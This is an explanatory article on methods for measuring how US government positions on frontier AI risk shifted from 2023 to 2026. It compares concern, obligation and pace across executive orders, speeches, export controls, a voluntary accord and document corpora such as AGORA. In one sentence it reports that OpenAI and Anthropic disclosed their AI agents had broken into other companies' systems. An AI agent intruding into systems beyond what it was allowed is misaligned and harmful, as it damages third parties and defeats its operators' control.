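# Measuring how government positions on frontier AI risk shift over time

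## What it means for a government's position to shift

Governments set out their thinking on artificial intelligence in executive orders, speeches, strategies and agency rules. Some of these discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the harm such models might do. Political scientists have methods for using documents to estimate where a party or politician stands, often on a left-right scale. The same methods could in principle track a government's position on frontier AI risk over time. The United States is a natural test case because its official language on the subject changed sharply between 2023 and 2026.

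Two statements by US leaders illustrate the change. In October 2023, President Joe Biden wrote in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), "Harnessing AI for good and realizing its myriad benefits requires mitigating its substantial risks." In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in *Remarks*, Roll Call, 2025).

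Most readers will see a shift here, but its size and nature are harder to determine. Biden's sentence comes from a legal instrument that directs federal agencies, while Vance's comes from a speech urging foreign governments to go easy on American companies. Each sentence is also a selected passage. Near the end of the same speech, Vance added that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", and Biden's order also speaks of letting the United States lead in AI. Comparing those two lines instead would close much of the gap. Measuring a change therefore requires a question that both documents address, one rule for placing both of them, and a difference larger than the choice of passage, speaker and occasion would produce on its own.

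### Position, stance, attention and scale

A position is where an actor stands on a defined policy question, such as how far safety rules should bind the developers of frontier AI. A stance is the attitude one passage or document expresses toward a named target. Vance's sentence expresses a hostile stance toward dwelling on safety, which is a different target from any particular safety rule. Researchers observe stances and infer a government's position from many of them.

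Attention, which political scientists also call salience, is how much an actor talks about a subject, regardless of what the actor says about it. Vance opened in Paris by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. A program that counts the word "safety" would score that remark as attention to safety, which is correct in a narrow sense.

Tone is a poor substitute for stance, as Roll Call's page shows. The page gives automatic sentiment scores for each passage, including scores from VADER, a tool that rates the tone of wording from −1 to +1. The passage about hand-wringing scores 0.923 and the later reassurance about safety scores 0.988. The page labels both "Very Positive", although they lean in different directions on safety. The scores presumably reflect cheerful vocabulary, since Vance talks about what excites him in the first passage and about brilliant innovators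 in the second. The page's topic labels are also questionable, with the remark about opportunity and safety coded as "Education" under a standard scheme for policy subjects.

Text scaling estimates a number that places each text on a dimension of disagreement. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2024) distinguishes it from annotation, which sorts texts into categories such as relevant and irrelevant. Nobody can observe the dimension directly. A dimension that a statistical model infers from the texts is called latent, and the researcher has to work out what its two ends stand for.

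The methods fall into three families. Counting and grouping words shows which terms and topics fill a government's documents, so it mostly measures attention. Statistical scaling places whole documents along a line based on differences in their word frequencies. In some versions, the researcher fixes the positions of some texts in advance. In LLM scoring, a large language model rates the stance of individual passages on a written scale, and the researcher averages the ratings.

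Any of these will return a number for any text, so the number needs testing. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same score. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the position it is supposed to measure. A simple model keeps the two apart. Let θ be the government's true position on some question, b the systematic error of the method and e its random error, so that the score is s = θ + b + e. Between two years the scores then differ by

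s₂ − s₁ = (θ₂ − θ₁) + (b₂ − b₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

Only the first bracket is the shift we want to measure. Poor reliability inflates the last bracket because each year's score has its own random error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the difference between two scores is about 1.4 times as noisy as either score. The middle bracket is the change in the method's bias. If a method scores every text as slightly too worried, the bias cancels when we compare years, but if the bias drifts, the method will report movement where there was none. Scores are comparable over time, meaning that the same score represents the same position in different years, when the middle bracket is zero.

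High reliability across a whole collection can mislead someone who is studying one actor. Le Mens and Gallego report a check on the human ratings they use as benchmarks. It splits the ratings at random into halves, correlates the two sets of averages, and corrects the result upward because an average of half the ratings is noisier than an average of all of them. The corrected correlation is .99 for 18 British party manifestos on economic policy, but .84 for the Conservative manifestos alone. Reliability can fall in this way even if the ratings are equally noisy, because one party's manifestos differ less from each other than from its rivals' manifestos, so the same noise makes up a larger share of the differences. The differences within one party are differences between years, which are what a tracker of one government has to detect.

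Drift in the middle bracket can come from a change of name. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order in September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that the new term refers broadly to AI, but researchers had long used "superintelligence" for machines far beyond human ability. A tracker that treats the term as a sign of alarm would record a large shift in September 2026 because of the renaming alone.

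Comparisons made by hand carry the same risk. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, compare the council of federal AI officers under Biden and Trump and find that 89% of Trump's members came from a previous job in government, compared with 19% of Biden's. But they coded Biden's members by their role before joining and Trump's by their current role, so some of the gap may come from the difference in coding.

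### Concern, obligation and pace

Governments answer at least three questions about frontier AI risk separately, and a single scale from "pro-safety" to "anti-safety" would mix them together.

*Concern* is how serious the government says frontier risks are, from overblown to grave. *Obligation* is how strictly it would bind developers, with four levels: no commitments, voluntary commitments, mandatory reporting and testing, or a licence required to release a model. *Pace* is whether it wants development to go faster or slower.

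The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, shows them diverging. A comparison with the two earlier texts follows.

| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Vance in Roll Call, February 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | "Substantial risks"; definitions cover help with weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | "Hand-wringing", though some safety concerns remain | "New national security considerations", mainly about cyberattacks |
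| Obligation | The Commerce Department "shall require" developers to report on training, security and test results | "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry | A voluntary framework, with access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners; no authority for mandatory licensing |
| Pace | The country should lead; testing before use | Faster | Best technology "deployed rapidly" |

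Between the Paris speech and the June 2026 order, the US government's concern rose, but its position on pace did not change. Obligation barely changed, since the order still objects to "overly burdensome regulation" and developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule in it. Biden's 2023 order and the 2026 order both treat the most capable models as a security problem. They differ greatly on obligation, because Biden's order made reporting compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They differ less on pace than the rhetoric suggests, because Biden's order never asks for development to slow down.

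A single scale would put the June 2026 order somewhere in the middle, where very different positions can get the same score. Suppose a researcher scores each of the three questions from 0 to 10, with 10 for the most cautious answer, and averages them. The average rises by one point if concern alone rises by three points, or if all three scores rise by one. In the first case the government worries more but does nothing about it, while in the second it has become somewhat more cautious across the board. A company planning a release would want to know which it faces. Human or machine readers asked for a single "pro-safety" score also have to decide for themselves how to weigh worry against rules, and they will not all decide alike, which makes the scores less reliable.

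Denford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a related subject, the government's own use of AI. They find that risk management remained in federal policy under Trump but went from an organizing principle to a supporting guardrail within a drive to adopt the technology. Counting uses of the phrase "risk management" could miss this change.

The June 2026 order does not mention biological weapons or the evasion of human control, both of which appear in the 2023 definitions. That may reflect lower concern, or only the order's focus on cybersecurity. It is safer to record no score for a question that a text does not address. Le Mens and Gallego similarly instruct the language model to answer "NA" when a text has no political content.

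### What officials believe, say and do

Ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing, the developer Anthropic received a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that the letter told the company to shut off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to further safeguards. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, treats the controls as unprecedented.

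A series built from the order alone would have shown obligation low and steady that month, which was accurate for the public statement but badly wrong for the government's conduct. A sincere view is what officials believe, a statement is what they choose to publish, and an action is what they do with the powers of the state. Text gives direct evidence of statements but only indirect evidence of views. It also gives some evidence of actions, because issuing an order or a rule is itself an action.

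Governments can also act without publishing what they do. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, argues that by October 2026 the administration was in effect running a licensing regime under a framework it had not released. Methods that score public documents cannot score that framework. What officials said in public, meanwhile, hardly changed. When six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September, Vance again praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which expresses a position on both pace and obligation.

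The June letter is weak evidence of the administration's general view about how to treat developers, because it went to one company, with which the administration was already fighting over a Pentagon contract. The letter is therefore not enough to conclude that actions show the real position and statements are noise.

A government's views are even harder to recover. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period of access to advanced models before release was 90 days in an earlier draft of the June order and about a month in the signed text. Presumably somebody in the government wanted the longer period. Published text records the outcome of bargaining, and the government may never have held a single view.

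Even when officials have clearly changed what they say, the reason can be uncertain. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column from May 2026, attributes the shift to a change of mind: officials who had sneered at safety concerns became alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. That may well be right, but an official who had always thought that government should step in once a model could break into important networks would also have said little in 2025 and a good deal in 2026. Both explanations predict much the same documents, and Le Mens and Gallego note that the validity of an estimate cannot exceed the information in the texts. Scaling can at best track the public position, which is still useful because companies and foreign governments have to plan around it.

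### Why forecasters want a series

People who forecast AI policy estimate the probability of events such as a US law requiring AI models to be tested before release. Without a consistent record of government positions over time, they have to rely on headlines and memory, which tends to favour whatever officials said last. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) illustrates the risk with technology companies that had bet heavily on the administration's early hands-off approach. By June 2026, a proposed system for vetting models had left some of them wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation.

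Dated scores on separate questions would let a forecaster see how often positions move, how far they move in a typical year, and whether concern tends to rise before obligation does. The last of these matters most for prediction. If concern usually rises first, the alarm of spring 2026 was an early warning of the controls that followed in June. Three years of scores for one country include only a couple of turning points to test this on, so a forecaster would want the same scores for other governments.

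## The US record from 2023 to 2026 as a test

A method for tracking a government's positions should first reproduce a known history. US policy on frontier AI since July 2023 provides one, with dated documents and two changes of direction. The first came with a new president in January 2025, and the second came under the same president in spring 2026. Close observers still disagree about the significance of the second change.

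### 2023: promises, then a reporting rule

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists their promises, which included testing the security of models before release and sharing information about managing risks. Eight more companies joined in September. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the testing would cover risks including biosecurity and cybersecurity, and independent experts would do part of it.

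Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30. The Federal Register text opens by referring to AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The July document, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), opens with "enormous promise and great risk". The phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a measure of concern should give the two documents similar scores.

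Obligation should jump because the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of very large models. According to LegisTrack's summary, the reports would cover training, ownership of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

### 2025: the reversal

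Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which according to Platformer effectively ended the safety testing requirements. Obligation therefore fell, and the preferred pace of development rose. The effect on concern is less certain. CIO Dive reports that Trump objected to Biden's order as burdensome and bad for innovation, and someone could believe that while still taking the risks seriously.

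Officials expressed scorn for the risks themselves mostly in speeches and remarks. After Vance's speech in Paris in February, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, attacked a "doomer industrial complex" ("doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects disaster from AI). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". A year after the Paris speech, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said Vance had sought to refocus the AI conversation "from safety to opportunity". Researchers seldom have an official's own account like this of how a speech was meant to shift the debate.

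In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Lutnick promised that the old standards would no longer hold innovators back, Platformer reported. Anyone scoring that remark would record a loosening, but voluntary testing continued. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for pre-release testing since 2024.

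The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, is harder to classify. It declares that the country is in a race for global dominance, and Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. One security passage recommends that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. A score averaged over the whole plan would barely reflect this passage, but it shows that an administration whose officials mocked doomers also had a written policy of checking models for dangerous abilities. The Wilson Center lists model evaluations among the work that agencies have since produced.

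The year's last big step came on December 11, when Trump signed an order seeking federal legislation to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's lighter approach. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives three reasons: differing state laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; some push companies to build ideological bias into models; and some reach beyond state borders. None of these is about how dangerous frontier models are, so the order is good evidence on obligation but poor evidence on concern. The White House also softened the order before Trump signed it, which the final text does not show. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the White House delayed an earlier draft after news reports and opposition from members of Congress, including some Republicans, and then added limits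 to the call for legislation.

The US still held this position in February 2026, when the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Kratsios's remarks in New Delhi.

### 2026: the second turn

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and gave about 50 companies access. According to Platformer, the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120. Officials began to discuss a formal government review of new models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give CAISI early access to theirs. A collection of official documents would miss much of what outsiders know about those weeks, because it comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters.

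The White House then wavered over an executive order, postponing it in late May after inviting leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. CIO Dive reports that tech executives and some of Trump's advisers had considered the draft's 90-day review too long. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls for up to 30 days of voluntary access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

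On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Egan points out that the government has not published the directive. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive barred foreign nationals but did not itself order the general shutdown that followed. This makes the directive hard to score on pace. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the controls had ended, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces.

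Meanwhile the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI released them on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on September 9 to publish it.

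Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, the same day Trump renamed AI in official usage. Trump called the pact "morally binding", Basu reports. It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". The companies also promised to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

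In October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On December 3 the task force and the six companies set deadlines for carrying out the Accord. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

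### What the 2026 turn meant

Platformer's view is that officials changed their minds about the risks of frontier AI, and several accounts of the June order support it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a "fundamental shift", and CIO Dive calls the order a "striking about-face". The best evidence for this view is how closely the new policy resembles the one Trump abolished. In January 2025 he ended a requirement to report safety test results, and about sixteen months later he asked developers to hand over the models themselves.

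On a narrower reading, officials came to fear hacking in particular and treated it as a national security issue, while their general view of AI risk did not change. Under the June order, only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is covered. A White House fact sheet issued later that month listed the order's aims as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership. The law firm Spencer Fane treats the order as implementing the Action Plan's security pillar. If so, the shift had begun in written policy in July 2025. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the year's events as the "securitisation of frontier AI".

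A tracker could test these readings by scoring the concern in government documents separately for each kind of harm. Concern should spread to biological weapons and to models escaping human control if officials have come to worry about AI in general, but stay with computer networks if they worry about hacking.

On the record so far, the narrower reading describes June better, but it fits December less well. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that companies will "monitor the alignment of models". Alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend, so the concern covers what models do unprompted as well as what criminals do with them. But the harm the statement describes is still intrusion into computer systems.

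Others doubt that risk was the main motive. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, saw a "vibe shift" in which the priority had become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The feud probably affected how Commerce treated Anthropic, but it cannot easily explain the restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. Electoral pressure is another possible motive, at least for September, when the midterm elections were weeks away. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, cited in the Straits Times report, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

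A separate argument is about whether US policy imposes obligations. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* interprets the June order as continuing the administration's preference for voluntary arrangements. A week before the export controls, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, faulted the order for setting up the framework of a regulatory system without making anything mandatory.

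After June 12, many observers began to doubt that the system was "voluntary". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the Lawfare article that called the system licensing in practice, so the two should not count as independent support. The Center leans left, but some on the right have made similar criticisms. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that Thierer expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

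If they are right, the ranking of the two administrations depends on what is measured, because Biden's government was stricter in its published rules and Trump's became stricter in its conduct. Conner lists basic facts about the August framework that remain unknown, including which models it covers, so nobody can settle the matter by reading it.

### The expected directions

The table compares each event with the latest earlier public text on the same question. It therefore gives unpublished actions a direction but does not compare later events with them. A question mark means careful readers disagree about the direction, and "no score" means there is no public text on the question.

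| Date | Event | Concern | Obligation | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments | Start | Start | Start |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Same | Stricter | Same |
| January 2025 | Revocation and replacement order | Lower? | Looser | Faster |
| February 2025 | Vance's Paris speech | Lower | Same | Same |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Same | Looser? | Same |
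| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Higher? | Same | Same |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | No score | Looser | Same |
| April–May 2026 | Reaction to Mythos Preview (mostly press reports) | Higher | Stricter? | Slower? |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Higher | Stricter? | Same |
| June 12, 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic (text unpublished) | Higher? | Stricter? | Slower? |
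| August 2026 | Voluntary framework (text unpublished) | No score | No score | No score |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord | Higher? | Stricter? | Same |
| December 3, 2026 | Audit and control deadlines | Same | Stricter? | Same |

The two main readings of 2026 disagree about how broadly concern rose between February and June, but they agree that it rose, so the June 2 entry for concern carries no question mark. The last rows have question marks for obligation because companies are asked to do more under the Accord and its deadlines than under the June order, but everything remains voluntary, so the level has not changed on the four-level scale (none, voluntary, mandatory reporting, licence). The first reactions that Basu reports were similarly divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote on X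 that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Why the second turn is the harder test

In January 2025 the president, party, speechwriters and favourite phrases all changed along with the policy. Any method that can tell Biden's documents from Trump's will show a sharp break there, even if it doesn't measure concern about AI risk. For example, a useless measure that scored every Biden text 8 for concern and every Trump text 3 would fall five points in January 2025 and appear to work, but it would show no change in 2026.

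Such a measure can look good on a simple count. Suppose a rule predicts lower concern, looser obligation and a faster pace when Trump takes office, and no change at any other event. It gets 15 of the table's 20 entries with a definite direction and no question mark right, because most of them are "same". It misses the stricter obligation of October 2023, the drop in concern in Paris, the move against state laws, and both entries for rising concern in spring 2026. Overall agreement of 75% would therefore be no evidence that a method works. Entries that record a change while the president stayed the same are much more informative.

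The June 2 order makes this difficult for methods that rely on vocabulary. Its opening section repeats the language of 2025, with a claim of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints that the prior administration placed" on developers and a promise of "global AI dominance". The new material is mostly in one section about testing and access, so a method that scores the whole document could easily place the order beside the Action Plan.

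A fair test would compare texts from the second Trump administration, preferably of the same kind. For obligation, the orders of December 2025 and June 2026 make a good pair because Trump signed them less than six months apart. Concern is harder to compare because the December order does not address it. The rise in concern looks large if the June order is compared with Vance's speech but small if it is compared with the Action Plan's passage on evaluating models, so a researcher has to choose the earlier text before seeing the scores.

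Even a pass would be only limited evidence. The firm expectation for the second turn is that concern rises while pace stays the same, and someone guessing at random among three directions for each question would get both right one time in nine.

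## Choosing the documents and dividing them into passages

To test a scaling method on the US record, a researcher first needs a collection of texts, usually called a corpus. The researcher has to decide whose words and which kinds of document to include, and how to divide long documents into passages that a person or program can score. Each decision can change the scores even when policy stays the same.

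### Whose words count

"The US government" covers several actors. The president signs executive orders, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy produces strategies and speeches, and agencies such as the Commerce Department write rules that companies must follow. Congress passes laws and can disagree with all of these actors, so its positions are better tracked in a separate series.

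Presidential documents are the natural core of a tracker, but there are few of them. The timeline of events from 2023 to 2026 has only four dates on which a president signed an order about how to treat AI developers. Cutting the orders into passages produces more scores but much less new information than the number of scores suggests, because the same officials drafted and cleared every passage in an order. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each order supplies m passages, and the scores of two passages from the same order have a correlation of ρ, then n passages are worth about

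n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four orders of 50 passages each give 200 scores, but if ρ is 0.2 they carry about as much information as 19.

Congress has the opposite problem, since its members introduce far more bills than they pass. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) used keywords to select 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between 2023 and April 2025. Roughly 30% of them concerned task forces. A bill that never passes is evidence of its sponsors' position, not Congress's, and the sponsors may not have written the text themselves. For example, one advocacy group's model bill was the basis for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 and shares substantial language with 11 other bills. Counting those twelve bills as separate expressions of concern would overstate how many people had thought the issue through.

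### How genre affects the score

Officials write differently depending on what a document is for.

| Genre | Purpose | Main audience | Legal boilerplate | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Direct federal agencies | Agencies, courts, affected companies | Heavy, mostly at the end | A few hundred to about 20,000 words |
| Strategy | Set aims and recommend actions | Agencies, industry, foreign governments | Little | Tens of pages |
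| Agency memo | Tell officials how to carry out a policy | Agency staff | Moderate | A few pages to several dozen |
| Speech | Persuade | The people in the room and the press | None | Up to a few thousand words |
| Bill or act | Create or change law | Courts, agencies, whoever the law binds | Heavy throughout | One page to over 300,000 words |

Speeches are good evidence on concern and pace but seldom bind anyone. The duties in an order or act are the best textual evidence on obligation. Strategies are harder to interpret because governments tend to promise more in them than they carry out, a tendency Iluobe and Selvan (2026) call "abundance bias" in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*.

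Their study of AI policy in Africa also gives a rough idea of how much genre matters. They rated how prominent safety was in national AI strategies and, separately, in speeches and public statements. Nine countries and the African Union have both ratings. Safety was less prominent in the speeches and statements for four of the ten (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), more prominent for South Africa and equally prominent for the other five. Ethiopia's rating was medium-high for its strategy but low for its speeches and statements. Some of these gaps may reflect real changes between the dates of the documents. But a tracker that used Ethiopia's strategy for one year and its speeches for the next would report a steep fall in concern, even if the government's position had not changed.

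### The AGORA collection

The largest ready-made source for US policy is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs with Purdue University. It covers laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that hosts the archive, says in its *Documentation* that AGORA aims to include all federal laws and regulations on AI since 2020, both proposed and enacted, and all executive orders. It includes other agency documents only if they are of major popular or scholarly interest, so a little-noticed memo that loosens a testing rule could be missing. Speeches are outside its scope.

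Human screeners choose the documents and usually divide them into segments. A language model drafts summaries, and an annotator then decides which of 77 tags apply. The tags cover risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and areas of application. A second annotator reviews the result.

To check the reliability of the tags, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. Average agreement was .83 on a measure called Gwet's AC1, on which 1 is perfect, with individual tags ranging from .43 to 1. That average is less impressive than it looks, because most tags do not apply to most documents. The measure is

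AC1 = (p − q) / (1 − q), with q = 2π(1 − π),

where p is the share of documents on which the annotators agree, π is how often the tag applies and q is an allowance for chance. In 2024 the average document carried about 10 of the 77 tags, which makes π about .13 for a typical tag. Two people who assigned such a tag at random, at that rate, would agree 77% of the time and score about .70. Anyone building a tracker on a few particular tags should check those tags by hand.

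A bigger limitation for measuring concern is that annotators tag only operative text, meaning text with practical effect. Screeners also reject documents that mention AI only in passing or in explanatory language, such as the "findings" at the start of a bill. These rules are sensible for an archive of regulation, but governments often use explanatory language to say how worried they are, as Biden did when he opened his 2023 order with AI's "promise and peril". AGORA's tags are therefore better suited to measuring obligations than concern, although a researcher can still score the preambles in its full texts.

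The archive had 168 fully annotated documents in July 2024. By June 2026 it had over 1,000, including 67 added in the previous four months, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). The team updates the downloadable version monthly; Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), from June 16, is version 1.30.0. Records can change when annotators review them after they first appear, so a study should keep a copy of the version it used. CSET has also brought in teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon to help find, screen and annotate documents. That should improve coverage, but it could also make a subject seem to be growing when only the search for documents has expanded.

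Most of AGORA's documents are proposals rather than policy in force. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify these documents by the risks they cover. It warns that patterns in its results reflect this mix of mostly federal proposals. It also reports that the model tends to label documents as covering a risk when they only contain governance language.

### The weight of the defence bills

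AGORA contains 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* shows that all but 36 come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy and authorize military spending. AGORA splits large acts like these into separate AI provisions and counts each provision as a document.

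When each provision counts as a document, defence acts supply 111 of the 147 documents, or 76%. But Congress passed only five of these acts in the period, and the other 36 documents come from 19 laws. If each law counts as one document instead, defence acts make up five of 24, or 21%. Both figures are correct, but a chart of "AI legislation" would look very different depending on whether it counted provisions or laws.

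The inclusion rule also affects the count. For the defence act signed in December 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory lists 37 AI-related sections, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts "nearly two dozen" provisions.

Dropping the defence acts would be a mistake because, as Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has happened in them. But a count of their provisions is a poor measure of concern about frontier AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that most of the 147 documents commission studies, support research or bring people together, and very few place concrete demands on AI systems. "Security" is the most common risk tag, probably because so many of the documents concern defence. Some documents tagged "safety" are about whether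 military systems can operate without GPS.

The relevant passages can be a tiny part of a document. Most of the December 2025 act's 1,259 pages don't belong in a study of frontier risk, but Section 1535 does. It sets up a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability).

### Other collections and their gaps

The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, publishes executive orders and regulations, and Congress.gov has the text of bills. Both are authoritative, but the researcher has to find the relevant documents.

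Hearings show what members of Congress worry about before they legislate. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 32,435 hearing transcripts, averaging more than 33,000 words each. Witnesses do much of the talking, so a program that doesn't distinguish between speakers could attribute a technology executive's opinions to Congress. Transcripts can also take months or years to appear, and the collection stops in January 2024, before most of the events a tracker would need to detect.

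*Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) introduces a corpus of governments' annual statements in the UN General Debate, which is useful for comparing countries because the genre and occasion stay fixed. However, each speech covers all of world affairs and may have only a sentence or two on AI. Digital Policy Alert, which Buza and Giardini (2026) use for their monthly summaries in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, is a downloadable record of policy changes in many countries. It links to official sources and is a good way to find documents, but because it records changes, it would show less about governments that keep repeating the same position.

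### Policy without a public text

Any collection will be missing the August testing framework and the June directive on Anthropic. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration would not disclose information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Gaps like these bias the scores if officials are more willing to publish some kinds of policy than others. Suppose we number the four levels of obligation from 0 (no commitments) to 3 (a licence), and a government takes ten actions in a year, six at level 1 and four at level 3. It publishes all six voluntary measures but only one of the four licensing measures. The true average is 1.8, but the published texts average about 1.3, and collecting them more thoroughly would not correct the difference.

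A researcher can at least list the documents that are known to exist but unavailable, with each one's date, issuing office and the source that reported it. Scores based on press accounts should stay in a separate column, because they reflect what journalists learned and chose to emphasize.

### When reading by hand makes more sense

Some corpora are too small for statistical methods. For their African study, Iluobe and Selvan had 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They decided against topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, and classifiers trained on labelled examples, because the statements were too few and too varied in genre, length and language to give stable results. Instead, they read every document in full and coded it against written criteria.

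That was a reasonable choice, although hand coding also has limits. All 14 strategies scored "high" on development emphasis and 13 scored "substantive" on the depth of their plans, so those two ratings barely distinguish the governments.

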